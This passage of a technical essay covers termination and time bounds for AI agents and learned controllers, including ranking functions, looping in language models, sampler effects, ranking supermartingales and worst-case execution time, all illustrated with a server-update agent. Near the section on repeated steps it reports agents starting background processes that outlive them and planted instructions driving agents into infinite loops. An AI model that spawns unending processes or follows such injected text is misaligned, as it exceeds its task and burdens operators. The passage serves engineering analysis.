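Their more practical proposal is a filter, which applies the judge to each output while the system runs and replaces any rejected output with a harmless one. The filter doesn't require a decision about all possible inputs, but the model must still halt, because the judge can't assess an output that never arrives. Most of the difficulty then lies in writing the judge. For the server agent, it is easy to write a judge that accepts only commands addressed to the 40 servers, but harder to write one that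 recognises every harmful command.

The journal version also proposes giving the AI system a reason to halt. Its utility would be U = R − C, where R is the reward for the state it reaches and C is a penalty that rises with running time until it exceeds any possible reward. Melo and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of halting, but it works only if the system actually maximises U, whereas a counter in the harness works whatever the system is trying to maximise.

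### Ranking functions

A proof can show that a program finishes on every input without checking each one. The standard method uses a *ranking function*, a measure of remaining work that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. If such a measure exists, the program must eventually stop.

The measure must take its values from an ordered set in which no sequence can decrease forever. The whole numbers from 0 up are suitable, because a sequence that starts at 120 can decrease at most 120 times. Positive fractions are unsuitable, because the sequence 1, ½, ¼ and so on never stops decreasing.

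Turing used this method in his three-page 1949 paper *Checking a Large Routine*. As Wiedijk explains in *A large routine*, the paper proves that a program for calculating factorials by repeated addition is correct and terminates. In Wiedijk's modern version of the program, an outer counter r goes from 1 to n. For each value of r, an inner counter s goes from 1 to r.

A suitable measure is the pair (n − r, r − s), in dictionary order. We compare the first numbers and look at the second only if the first are equal, just as a dictionary puts "az" before "ba". Each pass through the inner loop lowers r − s. Each pass through the outer loop resets s, which may raise r − s, but it also lowers n − r, so the pair still gets smaller.

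Robert Floyd made this a general method in 1967 by attaching measures to points in a program and proving that they fall as it runs. Alpern and Schneider require a quantity that cannot fall forever for liveness proofs, and engineers usually supply it this way.

For the server agent, let s be the number of servers left, including the current one, and let a be the number of attempts left on the current server. The run starts at (40, 3), and each attempt changes the pair in one of two ways:

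- If the attempt fails and a is more than 1, (s, a) becomes (s, a − 1).
- If the attempt succeeds, or fails when a is 1, (s, a) becomes (s − 1, 3).

The loop ends when s is 0. If the agent updates server 1 on the first try and then fails three times on server 2, the pair goes from (40, 3) to (39, 3), (39, 2), (39, 1) and (38, 3). Each pair is smaller than the one before it in dictionary order.

To get a limit on the number of attempts, we can combine the pair into one number, 3(s − 1) + a. It starts at 3 × 39 + 3 = 120. A failed attempt lowers it by 1, and a successful one lowers it by a, which is at least 1. It reaches 0 when no servers are left, so the agent makes at most 120 attempts.

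This proof holds whatever the model outputs, as long as the harness changes the two counters only by these rules. If the harness puts a failed server back at the end of the list with three fresh attempts, s doesn't fall and the proof no longer works. The proof also fails if the harness resets a to 3 whenever the model suggests a new plan.

If the pair falls in dictionary order at every step, the loop must end, but there may be no limit on the number of steps that can be known in advance. For example, if the model can choose how many attempts to allow on each new server, the pair might go from (40, 1) to (39, 1,000,000). This still counts as a fall, so the loop must end, but nobody can say in advance how many attempts it will take. A fixed limit of three attempts per server caps the total at 120 for 40 servers.

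The proof also assumes that each attempt ends, so converting the limit of 120 attempts into seconds requires a time limit on each one. If the model can take several turns during an attempt, the measure must include a third number, the turns left. A cap of ten turns per attempt would give at most 1,200 turns in total. Some programs that use chance have no ranking function of this kind, even though they halt with probability one. An example is a program that tosses a coin until it lands heads.

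### Programs that find the proof

Checking a ranking function is usually much easier than finding one, but a computer can do both efficiently for some simple loops. Ben-Amram explains in *Ranking Functions for Linear-Constraint Loops* that if linear inequalities describe everything a loop does, an algorithm can find a linear ranking function, or establish that there is none, in polynomial time. A loop without a linear ranking function may still terminate.

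*Termination Analysis without the Tears* describes a trade-off between two kinds of tools for proving that programs finish. Some give strong guarantees about their own behaviour but work only on a narrow class of programs, while others apply widely but may fail unpredictably. Its example of the second kind is Terminator, which Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2006) describe in *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*. Terminator was the first automatic tool to handle program fragments of more than 20,000 lines with nested loops and pointers.

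Terminator collects several partial measures, each covering some of the ways round a loop, rather than looking for one measure that falls at every step. Partial measures are easier to find but harder to check, because it isn't enough for one of them to fall at each step.

Suppose the harness keeps one list of servers to update and another of servers to retry. When an attempt fails, the harness moves the server to the retry list, then moves it back to the update list when its turn comes again. Every move shortens one of the lists, but a server with a broken disk can go back and forth forever, and after two moves both lists are as long as before.

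Terminator therefore compares every state with every later state at the same point in the program, however many steps lie between them. In each pair, at least one measure must be lower in the later state. The two lists fail this test after two moves.

Passing the test guarantees termination because of Ramsey's theorem. Suppose a program passes but has an infinite run. That run must visit some point in the code infinitely often. We label each pair of these visits with a measure that fell from the first visit to the second. There are only finitely many measures, so by Ramsey's theorem there is an infinite set of visits in which every pair has the same label. That measure would then fall forever, which is impossible.

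The tool builds its set of measures as follows:

1. Start with an empty set of measures.
2. Look for a possible path around a loop on which no measure in the set falls.
3. If there is no such path, report that the program terminates.
4. Otherwise, look for a measure that falls on this path, add it to the set and return to step 2.

One of Cook and colleagues' examples is a loop that repeats as long as x is less than y. On each pass, it adds 1 to x if z is greater than x, and otherwise adds 1 to z. Terminator might first find the path that adds to x, for which y − x is a suitable measure. The other path needs a second measure, such as x − z. Between any two passes, at least one of these measures has fallen. If x has risen, y − x has fallen, and otherwise only z has risen, so x − z has fallen.

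To carry out step 2, Terminator rewrites the program so that it can save a copy of its state at any moment and compare later states with the copy. The new program can reach a marked error location exactly when some pair of states is not covered. This turns a liveness question into a safety question, which existing tools could handle. Safety questions about arbitrary programs are undecidable too, so Terminator can still fail. When it cannot prove termination, it can show the programmer a path into the suspected loop and the cycle that might repeat.

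The paper's opening example is a bug in a Windows driver for serial devices. A loop requests data from another driver until it has received a certain number of bytes. If the other driver keeps reporting success but returns zero bytes, the count never rises and the loop can run forever. Agent harnesses can have the same bug if they treat a tool's report of success as progress. The server agent avoids it by counting down its remaining attempts, whatever the installer reports.

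### Language models as predictors

Language models are good at judging whether a program terminates. Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *CWM*, tested this on C programs that they had translated into Python. When their model, CWM, and Alibaba's Qwen3 could reason before answering, both were right about 94 percent of the time on the first try. The researchers had expected the task to be hard because the general problem is undecidable, but undecidability only guarantees that some programs are hard to judge, not that typical ones are.

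Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, ran a larger test, with 2,328 C programs from the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification. About 66 percent of the programs terminate on every input. The competition's scoring heavily penalises mistakes:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly answers "terminates" | +2 |
| Correctly answers "doesn't terminate", with valid evidence | +1 |
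| Correctly answers "doesn't terminate", without valid evidence | 0 |
| Answers "unknown" | 0 |
| Wrongly answers "doesn't terminate" | −16 |
| Wrongly answers "terminates" | −32 |

To reduce mistakes, Sultan and colleagues sampled ten answers per program and recorded "unknown" if the answers differed. With this method, GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them second and third among the competition's tools, behind the specialised tool PROTON. Weaker models improved greatly when ten answers were sampled instead of one, with Qwen3-32B rising from 225 to 2,895 and GPT-4o from −5,145 to 546. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the others from 2025, so current models probably do better.

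The models were much worse at backing up their answers. To show that a program doesn't terminate, a model had to provide a graph of an infinite run, which a separate program checked. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program doesn't terminate, its graph passed the check only 41.4 percent of the time, compared with 40.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most rejected graphs had the right format but didn't describe a valid infinite run.

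The models did better when Sultan and colleagues asked for a condition on the inputs, such as "runs forever if x is negative and y is zero". On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly the right condition 87 percent of the time on the first try, compared with 80 percent for the graphs. On 40 harder programs involving squares and products, it was right 76.7 percent of the time.

An engineer who needs a guarantee cares most about the answer "terminates", and the test didn't require any evidence for that answer. A high score therefore shows that a model guesses well. Scores also fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that do several things at once. Agent harnesses often do this, so a model's answer about one deserves less trust than the overall scores suggest.

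A model's guess is much more useful if another program can check it. Sultan and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models suggest ranking functions. A wrong suggestion wastes some computing time, but it cannot lead to a false proof if the checker is sound.

Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert divided the work in a similar way when they proposed *neural ranking functions* in 2022. Their method runs a program on sample inputs and trains a small neural network so that its output falls at each recorded step. A solver then searches for any possible step at which the output doesn't fall. If the solver proves that no such step exists and that the output cannot fall forever, the network is a valid ranking function. The server agent doesn't need a neural network, since 3(s − 1) + a is enough, but a solver could check that formula in the same way by going through the two ways an attempt can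 change the counters.

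## Whether language models and learned controllers finish

The server agent makes at most 120 attempts, but this limits its running time only if each attempt ends. Every attempt includes at least one reply from a language model, and nothing in the model limits the length of a reply. Whether and when a reply ends depends on chance, so we need to know how likely it is to end and how soon. We need to know the same about a robot steered by a neural network reaching its goal, because wind or a slipping wheel can set the robot back at any moment.

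### The end-of-text token

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A small program called a sampler picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. One of the tokens marks the end of the text, and the reply is complete when the sampler picks it.

Generating a reply is like tossing a coin until it lands heads, except that the chance of heads changes from toss to toss. Let pₜ be the chance that the reply ends at step t, given that it hasn't ended earlier. The chance that it is still going after n steps is then (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

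*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) shows that a model's reply ends with probability one exactly when either pₜ equals 1 at some step t or the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … grows without limit. Here pₜ is the probability that the reply ends at step t, given that it hasn't ended earlier.

Suppose first that the chance of ending is at least 0.001 at every step. The sum of these chances grows without limit, so the reply ends with probability one. The probability that it runs past 10,000 tokens is at most 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000.

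Now suppose the chance of ending at step t is 1/(t + 1)², or 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second and 1/16 at the third. These chances add up to only about 0.645. Each factor in the product is 1 − 1/(t + 1)², which equals t(t + 2)/(t + 1)². Most terms cancel when we multiply the first n factors, leaving (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)), which approaches one half as n grows. So half of all replies never end, although each could have ended at any step. Someone testing this model would see 45 percent of replies end within nine tokens, and only another 5 percent would ever end after that.

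Ending with probability one can also be a weak guarantee. Du and colleagues construct a small model whose chance of ending at step t is 1/(t + 1). The sum of these chances grows without limit, so every reply ends with probability one. But the probability that a reply is still going after n steps is 1/(n + 1), which falls so slowly that the average length is infinite.

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Du and colleagues proved that any transformer with a fixed number of layers stops generating text with probability one if the sampler follows its probabilities exactly. The vocabulary is finite and the numbers in the final layer stay within fixed bounds however long the text gets, so the chance of ending at each step can't fall below some positive constant.

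The proof does not show how large that constant is. If it were one in a trillion, a reply could average a trillion tokens, which would take about 300 years at 100 tokens per second. The proof also requires that the sampler be able to choose any token, but most samplers exclude some.

### Samplers that discard the end token

Samplers usually discard unlikely tokens, because one bizarre choice can spoil a reply. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token. *Top-k sampling* picks at random among the k most probable. *Nucleus sampling*, also called top-p, keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their combined probability to reach a threshold such as 0.9. If the end token is among the discarded tokens at every step, the reply never ends.

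*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) proves that a sampler that discards tokens can make generation run forever, even with a model that would otherwise end with probability one. Its example is a model that always ranks the end token last, so a sampler that discards even the single lowest-ranked token at each step never picks it.

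They also looked for the problem in trained models. They gave small recurrent networks, an older type of language model, the first ten tokens of Wikipedia passages and counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training example. Under greedy decoding, about 12 percent reached that limit with one type of network and 1.5 percent with another. None did when sampling from the full probability distribution. With GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, and a lower limit of 500 tokens, 37.9 percent of continuations reached the limit under greedy decoding. Some of these continuations might still have ended later.

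Welleck and colleagues offer two remedies. The simpler one is to stop the sampler from ever discarding the end token. The chance of ending is then at least as high as the model's own probability for that token, so a model whose chance of ending never falls below some positive minimum keeps its guarantee of finishing. The other is to redesign the model so that the probability of the end token rises at every step. This cut GPT-2's non-termination rate from 37.9 percent to zero, but raised its perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, from 20.9 to 27.3.

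Discarding tokens can also prevent a reply from ending once it has started to repeat itself. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) works out when such a reply can still stop repeating. If the sampler uses a threshold of 0.9, for example, it has no other token to choose from once the model gives the next token of the repeated passage a probability of at least 0.9. If this continues to hold at every token in the passage, the repetition never ends.

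They tested eleven open models by feeding them passages repeated up to 200 times. With the 0.9 threshold, between 71 and 100 percent of passages left the model unable to stop repeating during the last ten repetitions. When no tokens were discarded, the model could always stop repeating, though the probability could be tiny. A lower *temperature*, which makes the sampler favour probable tokens more strongly, makes it easier for the model to get stuck. At a temperature of 0.7, applied before the threshold, a token with a probability of 0.823 is enough to reach the 0.9 threshold.

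Many samplers penalise tokens that have already appeared. Chen and Wang show that a penalty of limited size may not stop a loop, because the model's score for a repeated token can rise enough to outweigh it. A penalty that keeps growing can guarantee that the loop ends. A popular penalty called DRY grows with the length of the repeated text, but to protect formatting it restarts the count at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. Loops in lists and structured data can therefore continue despite the penalty. This matters for agents because tool calls are usually structured data.

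Chen and Wang instead added a penalty that grows with the number of repetitions. In 1,800 structured replies from five models, loops that ran to the length limit fell from 150 to zero. But escaping a loop doesn't guarantee that the reply ends, because the model can keep writing something else.

### Reasoning models that loop

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which has made looping common again. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. A reply counted as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its replies, compared with 4 percent for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it had learned from. The small model looped on 51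 percent of the hardest problems and 13 percent of the easiest.

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a test made up of 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, such as long division, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. The table compares looping on these tasks with looping on the 30 AIME problems from 2025.

| Model, with reasoning | AIME 2025 | LoopBench |
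|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.7% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 3.3% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0% | 4.7% |

The last two were among the strongest models of 2025, and they still looped on about one in 20 of these tasks. Their successors may loop less, but a low looping rate on ordinary problems is weak evidence of this, since both models had a looping rate of zero on AIME.

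Looping can leave the user with no answer. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave seven open models programming tasks and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. For several combinations of model and test, more than half of the replies reached the limit while the model was still reasoning, so they contained no program. Of the replies that ran out this way, 94 percent contained a loop. These figures probably overstate the problem in everyday use, because Twist and colleagues used greedy decoding. Pipis and colleagues note that most providers of reasoning models recommend a higher temperature to avoid loops.

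Pipis and colleagues explain why a model can go round in circles even when its training examples make progress. Suppose that at some point in the examples, the right next step follows 70 percent of the time and a return to the start follows 30 percent of the time. A model that can't tell the right step from four wrong ones will divide the 70 percent equally, giving each of the five 14 percent. Returning to the start is then the most probable single choice, so under greedy decoding the model returns to the start every time it reaches that point.

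Small transformers trained on a path-finding puzzle with these proportions did loop. Under greedy decoding they found the goal 5.5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing among the five paths. Raising the temperature made loops much rarer, but it didn't make the models better at identifying the right step. In a version of the puzzle where the training examples also explored wrong paths, solutions at a temperature of 1 were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

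Repeating a passage also makes a model more likely to keep repeating it. In the path-finding puzzle, one pure loop in every 1,000 training examples was enough to cause this. Once a trained model started looping, its probability of returning to the start climbed towards 1. The chance of escape measured at the beginning of a loop is therefore a poor guide to the chance after 50 repetitions.

A program that detects repeated text will catch many of these failures but not all. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) sorts futile reasoning into three patterns. Verbatim repetition made up 13 percent of cases at the lowest difficulty and fell to 2 percent as problems got harder. Another 30 to 40 percent consisted of endless new attempts, with no recognition that the approach was hopeless. The rest reached an answer through plausible but wrong reasoning. A token limit stops endless new attempts, which a repetition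 detector may miss.

Developers can also train models not to enter loops. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a short training stage for this purpose. The stage finds the token at which a loop began and trains the model to prefer other tokens that it had ranked as plausible there. The paper's reason for adding this stage is that one looping reply can stall an agent's entire run.

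### Agents that repeat steps

An agent can loop even if every reply ends, because the harness calls the model again after each tool result. MAST, a catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems from UC Berkeley, has separate entries for agents that repeat steps without making progress and agents that don't recognise when the task is complete. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) puts these at 15.7 and 12.4 percent of failures. Stopping before the task is complete accounts for 6.2 percent.

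Repeated steps were also the most common failure in that paper's tests of newer models, with 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. But for Gemini 3 Flash, they appeared in 71 percent of successful runs and 59 percent of failed ones. A harness that halted the agent at the first repeated step would have ended most of those successful runs. The server agent also has good reason to repeat an installation command after a network fault.

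When agents do get stuck, the harness often has to end the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In one part of a benchmark, the harness ended nearly half of the runs. In most failed runs, the record already contained evidence that the agents should stop, but none of them acted on it.

Harness limits have to cover the part of the program that repeats. Hou and colleagues point out that developers sometimes put a limit in the wrong place. The web-search loop described earlier contains a break command, but it exits only an inner loop that processes tool requests, so the outer loop, which calls the model, continues.

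Some agents also start processes that keep running after the agents themselves have finished. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system. The agents got into long conversations that consumed resources, and they readily responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no condition for ending. The server agent might do this if asked to "keep an eye on" server 18. Its reply and its loop would end, but a script would keep checking the server every minute.

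An attacker can make all of this more likely. *Agents of Chaos* cites earlier research in which instructions planted in an agent's input caused infinite loops more than 80 percent of the time. A probability of finishing measured on ordinary tasks doesn't apply when someone is trying to keep the agent running.

### Work that falls on average

Suppose the company drops the limit of three attempts and lets the agent retry each server until the update succeeds. An ordinary ranking function can no longer count down the attempts, because an unlucky run can include any number of them. But if each attempt has a good chance of success, the remaining work still falls on average.

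A *ranking supermartingale* is a measure of remaining work that never goes below zero and whose expected value falls by at least a fixed positive amount at every step until the program ends. The measure itself may stay the same or rise on any particular step. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024) traces the idea to a 2013 paper by Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan.

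If such a measure exists and starts at V₀, the program ends with probability one and takes at most V₀/ε steps on average. *Supermartingales, Ranking Functions and Probabilistic Lambda Calculus* (2021) states this result in a general form. Each step lowers the measure by at least ε on average, and its total decrease can't exceed V₀, so the average number of steps can't exceed V₀/ε.

For the server agent, the measure is the number of servers left, which starts at 40. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, the measure falls by an average of 0.8 per attempt, so the agent needs at most 40/0.8 = 50 attempts on average. For the coin that we toss until it lands heads, the measure is 1 before the first head and 0 afterwards. It falls by an average of one half on the next toss, so the average number of tosses is at most two. Similarly, a reply with at least a 0.001 chance of ending at every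 token has an average length of at most 1,000 tokens.

An average of 50 attempts does not limit how long any single run can take. From the average alone, we can conclude only that the agent has at most a 10 percent chance of needing 500 or more attempts. *Guaranteed Bounds* describes a stronger result for measures that, like this one, can change only by a limited amount at each step. For these measures, the probability of a very long run falls exponentially with its length. In this example we can calculate the probability directly, and the agent has about a 0.5 percent chance of needing more than 60 attempts.

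All of this depends on every attempt having a 0.8 chance of success, whatever happened before it. A server with a broken disk will never accept the update. If one server in 1,000 has a broken disk, there is a 3.9 percent chance that at least one of the 40 does, in which case the agent never finishes. A company that measured an average success rate of 0.8 over many servers would miss this, because the average doesn't show that some servers have no chance of success.

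The limit of three attempts prevents endless retries, but the agent may give up on a server that it could have updated with more attempts. Even if every disk works, each attempt fails with probability 0.2, so the agent gives up on a given server with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. Over 40 servers, there is a 27 percent chance that it leaves at least one without the update. Raising the limit to six attempts would reduce that chance to about 0.3 percent and still guarantee at most 240 attempts in total.

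A language model makes it harder to justify a fixed minimum chance of success, ε, for each attempt. A failed command stays in the text that the model continues, and repetition tends to make a model more confident in repeating, so each attempt may be less likely to succeed than the one before. To prove an average running time, the engineer would need an ε that holds after every possible history, but tests can estimate the chance of success only for the histories that occurred in them.

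### Certificates for learned controllers

Ranking supermartingales are more useful for machines whose movements engineers can model mathematically. *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (2016) explains that the measure can fall until a system reaches any chosen set of states, not just until a program ends. For a robot, that set might be its charging dock, which it has to reach without falling off an edge. A *reach-avoid* guarantee gives a minimum probability that the robot reaches its target without first entering an unsafe state.

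*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) uses supermartingales to prove such guarantees for *learned controllers*, neural networks that choose a machine's actions. The proof needs a measure V, which acts as a certificate. In a simple version, it has to meet four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 wherever the robot may start.
- V is at least some number λ, greater than 1, in every unsafe state.
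- As long as the robot is outside the target and V is below λ, each step lowers V by at least ε on average.

The last condition makes V a ranking supermartingale, so with probability one the robot eventually reaches the target or a state where V is at least λ. Since V starts at no more than 1 and never rises on average, it reaches λ with probability at most 1/λ. If it reached λ more often than that, its average would exceed 1. The robot therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

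A robot starts at 2 metres on a straight track, with its dock at 0 metres and a drop at 10 metres. At each step the controller moves it one metre towards the dock, but 20 percent of the time the wind pushes it one metre towards the drop instead. If x is the robot's position, we might try V = x/2, which is 1 at the start and 5 at the drop, and falls by 0.3 on average at each step. This V certifies that the robot reaches the dock safely at least 80 percent of the time, since 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

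A better choice is V = 2ˣ/4, which is also 1 at the start but is 256 at the drop. Each step reduces V by a fifth on average, which is always at least 0.1 outside the dock. This certifies a probability of at least 99.6 percent for the same robot, and the true probability is about 99.999 percent. A low certified probability may therefore mean only that nobody has found a good certificate.

The certificate that gives the better probability gives a worse bound on the average time. With V = x/2, the robot takes at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, steps on average to reach the dock or the drop. With V = 2ˣ/4, the bound is 1/0.1, or 10 steps. An engineer who needs both guarantees can use both certificates, since each is a valid proof about the same controller.

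Real controllers are too complicated for anyone to guess V, so a second neural network usually learns it. As with neural ranking functions, a separate program then checks what the network has learned, here against the four conditions. Because the robot's position and speed vary continuously, the program divides the possible values into small cells and calculates how much V can vary within each. If it finds a cell where a condition may fail, training continues with examples from that cell.

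*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) extends the approach to long tasks by splitting them into shorter ones, each with its own controller and certificate. If a journey has five legs and the robot completes each safely with probability at least 0.99, it completes the whole journey safely with probability at least 0.99⁵, or about 95 percent. This bound holds only if each certificate covers every state in which the previous leg might end.

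These guarantees also depend on the world model. For the robot on the track, V = 2ˣ/4 stops falling on average if the wind pushes it back a third of the time rather than a fifth. The 99.6 percent guarantee is then unproven, even though the controller hasn't changed.

Checking also gets much harder as the number of measured quantities grows. With 100 cells per quantity, a robot described by two quantities needs 10,000 cells, and one described by six needs a trillion. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens, so nobody can check a certificate for such a model cell by cell.

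## Calculating how long a task can take

We know from its ranking function that the server agent makes at most 120 attempts. To convert that number into seconds, we need the longest time that one attempt can take. Suppose each attempt consists of one model call, which the harness cuts off after 20 seconds, and one tool call, which it cuts off after 30. The calls then take at most 120 × (20 + 30) = 6,000 seconds in total. This leaves 1,200 seconds of the two hours, or 10 seconds per attempt, for everything else the harness does.

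Suppose an engineer lets the harness retry each failed tool call once, a common precaution against network faults. An attempt can then take 20 + 30 + 30 = 80 seconds and the run can take 9,600 seconds, which exceeds the 7,200-second limit. Checking the proof that the agent terminates would not reveal this, because the retry doesn't change the number of attempts.

The company will also want a timer that halts the agent at 7,200 seconds whatever happens. The calculation is still useful because it shows whether the agent can make all its permitted attempts before the timer goes off. If the model could take ten turns per attempt, a run could take up to 1,200 turns and 60,000 seconds, or nearly 17 hours, and the timer might end many runs early.

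### Worst-case execution time

Engineers who build flight and engine controllers have long needed limits of this kind. The longest time a program can take on a particular machine is its *worst-case execution time*, or WCET. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, 2008) is the standard survey of ways to calculate it. Because of the halting problem, no method works for every program, so programmers of these controllers put a fixed limit on every loop.

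A static analysis calculates an upper limit on the WCET without running the program:

1. It works out which paths through the program are possible and how often each loop can repeat.
2. It finds the longest time that each block of instructions can take on the hardware.
3. It finds the path with the largest total.

The third step is often an optimisation problem. If block i runs xᵢ times and takes at most tᵢ each time, the upper bound on the total time is the largest possible value of x₁t₁ + x₂t₂ + …, given what is known about the paths. For the server agent with retries, we maximise 20m + 30c + 30r, where m is the number of model calls, c the number of first tool calls and r the number of retries. Since m is at most 120, c is at most m and r is at most c, the maximum is 9,600 seconds. If the harness allows only 30 retries in the whole run, the maximum drops to 6,900 seconds, so the engineer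 can keep some retries and still meet the two-hour limit.

Modern processors make the second step difficult. They keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and an instruction takes much longer if its data isn't there. In the studies that Wilhelm and colleagues compare, the delay for missing data grew from 4 processor cycles in 1995 to between 60 and 200 in 2005.

Assuming the worst for each instruction separately can even give a total that is too low. On one Motorola processor, finding an instruction in the cache sometimes makes the whole program slower. The processor uses the time saved to fetch the instructions it predicts will come next, and a wrong prediction fills the cache with instructions the program doesn't need. The server agent's sum avoids this problem because the limits of 20 and 30 seconds apply whatever happened earlier in the run.

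Many companies skip the analysis, run the program repeatedly and take the longest time they observe. Wilhelm and colleagues point out that this tends to underestimate the worst case, since the tests cover only some of the possible runs. For example, in *Agentic Driving Coach*, Prahlad, Fan and Kim (2026) timed 300 calls to each of three language models and set each model's longest time as its deadline, which was 250 milliseconds for the middle-sized one. When the models then coached a simulated driver, some calls still missed the deadline. The researchers attribute this to the load from the rest of the program, the frequency of the calls and the changing inputs.

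The longest time measured in testing is an unreliable upper limit, even if conditions stay the same. Suppose a company times 300 model calls and the agent then makes 120 more. If all 420 times are independent and follow the same distribution, each call is equally likely to be the longest. The chance that at least one of the agent's calls takes longer than the measured maximum is therefore 120 in 420, or about 29 percent.

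Static analysis, by contrast, gives limits that are safe but too high, by 15 percent in one study that Wilhelm and colleagues cite and by 30 to 50 percent in another. The limits are also only as reliable as the model of the hardware, and manufacturers rarely publish enough detail to check that model. The tools in the survey handled a single processor, and most assumed that nothing interrupts the program. An agent's harness usually shares a server with other programs, and it spends much of its time waiting for a network, so it is far from meeting those conditions.

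### Neural networks on shared hardware

The first step of the analysis, counting the work, works well for neural networks because a feed-forward network passes data once through a fixed series of layers, doing the same arithmetic for every input. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) translate such networks into simple code for aircraft and calculate an upper limit on the time each layer can take. For one image-recognition network, these limits added up to 29 billion cycles on a single processor core. Dividing the work among four cores reduced this to 26.8 billion.

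Hardware timing is harder to calculate because cores that share a memory slow each other down. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues added a margin to every limit instead of analysing this effect. In their tests, the layer that loads the input took more than three times as long with four cores running as with one. Another layer took about twice its usual time in one of ten measurements, which a shorter test could have missed.

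Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), where programs share even more hardware. *PairSight* (2026) attributes the slowdown of networks that share a GPU to competition for its cache and memory. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026), moving the program that directs the work onto the GPU made finishing times 1.4 to 2.4 times less variable for three image networks, but it did not eliminate competition for memory.

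Engineers can get predictable times if they control the hardware. *DARIS* (2025) describes an earlier system that runs one network at a time, which makes times predictable but means the GPU gets less work done. *MultiVic* (2025) proposes a processor in which each core has its own private memory. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calculates a safe limit on a GPU task's running time by controlling which parts of the task can run together. A company that rents a language model over the internet can't do any of this, because it doesn't control the machine or know who else is using it.

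*Token Latency Fairness* (2026) expresses the time for one reply as the time to the first token plus the number of tokens times the average time per token. If the first token takes 2 seconds and the average time per token is 0.02 seconds, a reply of 900 tokens takes 20 seconds. Both times depend on the server's load, so a cap of 900 tokens doesn't guarantee that the reply finishes within 20 seconds.

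Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, ran an open model, Qwen3-8B, on a single GPU and increased the load from 8 simultaneous requests to 56. The GPU's total output tripled, but each reply arrived at about half the speed. A 45-second deadline left time for about 600 tokens instead of 1,500, and the share of replies that met it fell from 79.2 percent to 1.4 percent.

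Nobody can calculate a worst-case time for a rented model, so the harness has to impose one. It abandons any call still running after 20 seconds and counts the attempt as failed. The sum of 6,000 seconds is valid only because of this cutoff.

A strict cut-off can discard the most useful replies. In another experiment, Barazandeh and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 decide whether to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples, and the system automatically rejected a sample if the answer was late. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, late answers were worth about five times as much on average as on-time ones, because the answers that needed the most thinking were also the biggest improvements over automatic rejection. A 20-second limit may likewise do the most harm on servers with unusual faults, where the agent needs the most time to think.

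*TimelyLLM* (2024) uses "worst-case execution time" to mean the number of tokens left to generate divided by the recent generation speed. This is a reasonable estimate for scheduling, but it is much weaker than a limit because the reply will take longer if the server slows down.

### Timed automata

Adding up the longest time each step can take is enough for an agent that does one thing at a time. The calculation is harder when a stop signal can arrive at any moment or several programs run at once. A *model checker* can help in these cases by examining every possible run of a mathematical model. UPPAAL is a long-established model checker for models with clocks.

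UPPAAL's models are *timed automata*. A timed automaton moves between locations, such as "waiting". It also has clocks that all advance at the same rate, and a move can reset any of them to zero. Conditions on the clocks determine when a move is allowed and how long the automaton may stay in a location. Several automata can run side by side and make certain moves together.

A small model of the server agent needs two automata:

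- The agent is *thinking*, *waiting* or *halted*. Its clock x restarts whenever it begins to think or wait. It can think for at most 20 seconds and wait for at most 30.
- The tool is *idle*, *running* or *hung*. It starts running when the agent begins to wait. A running tool may return at any moment or become hung, and a hung tool never returns.
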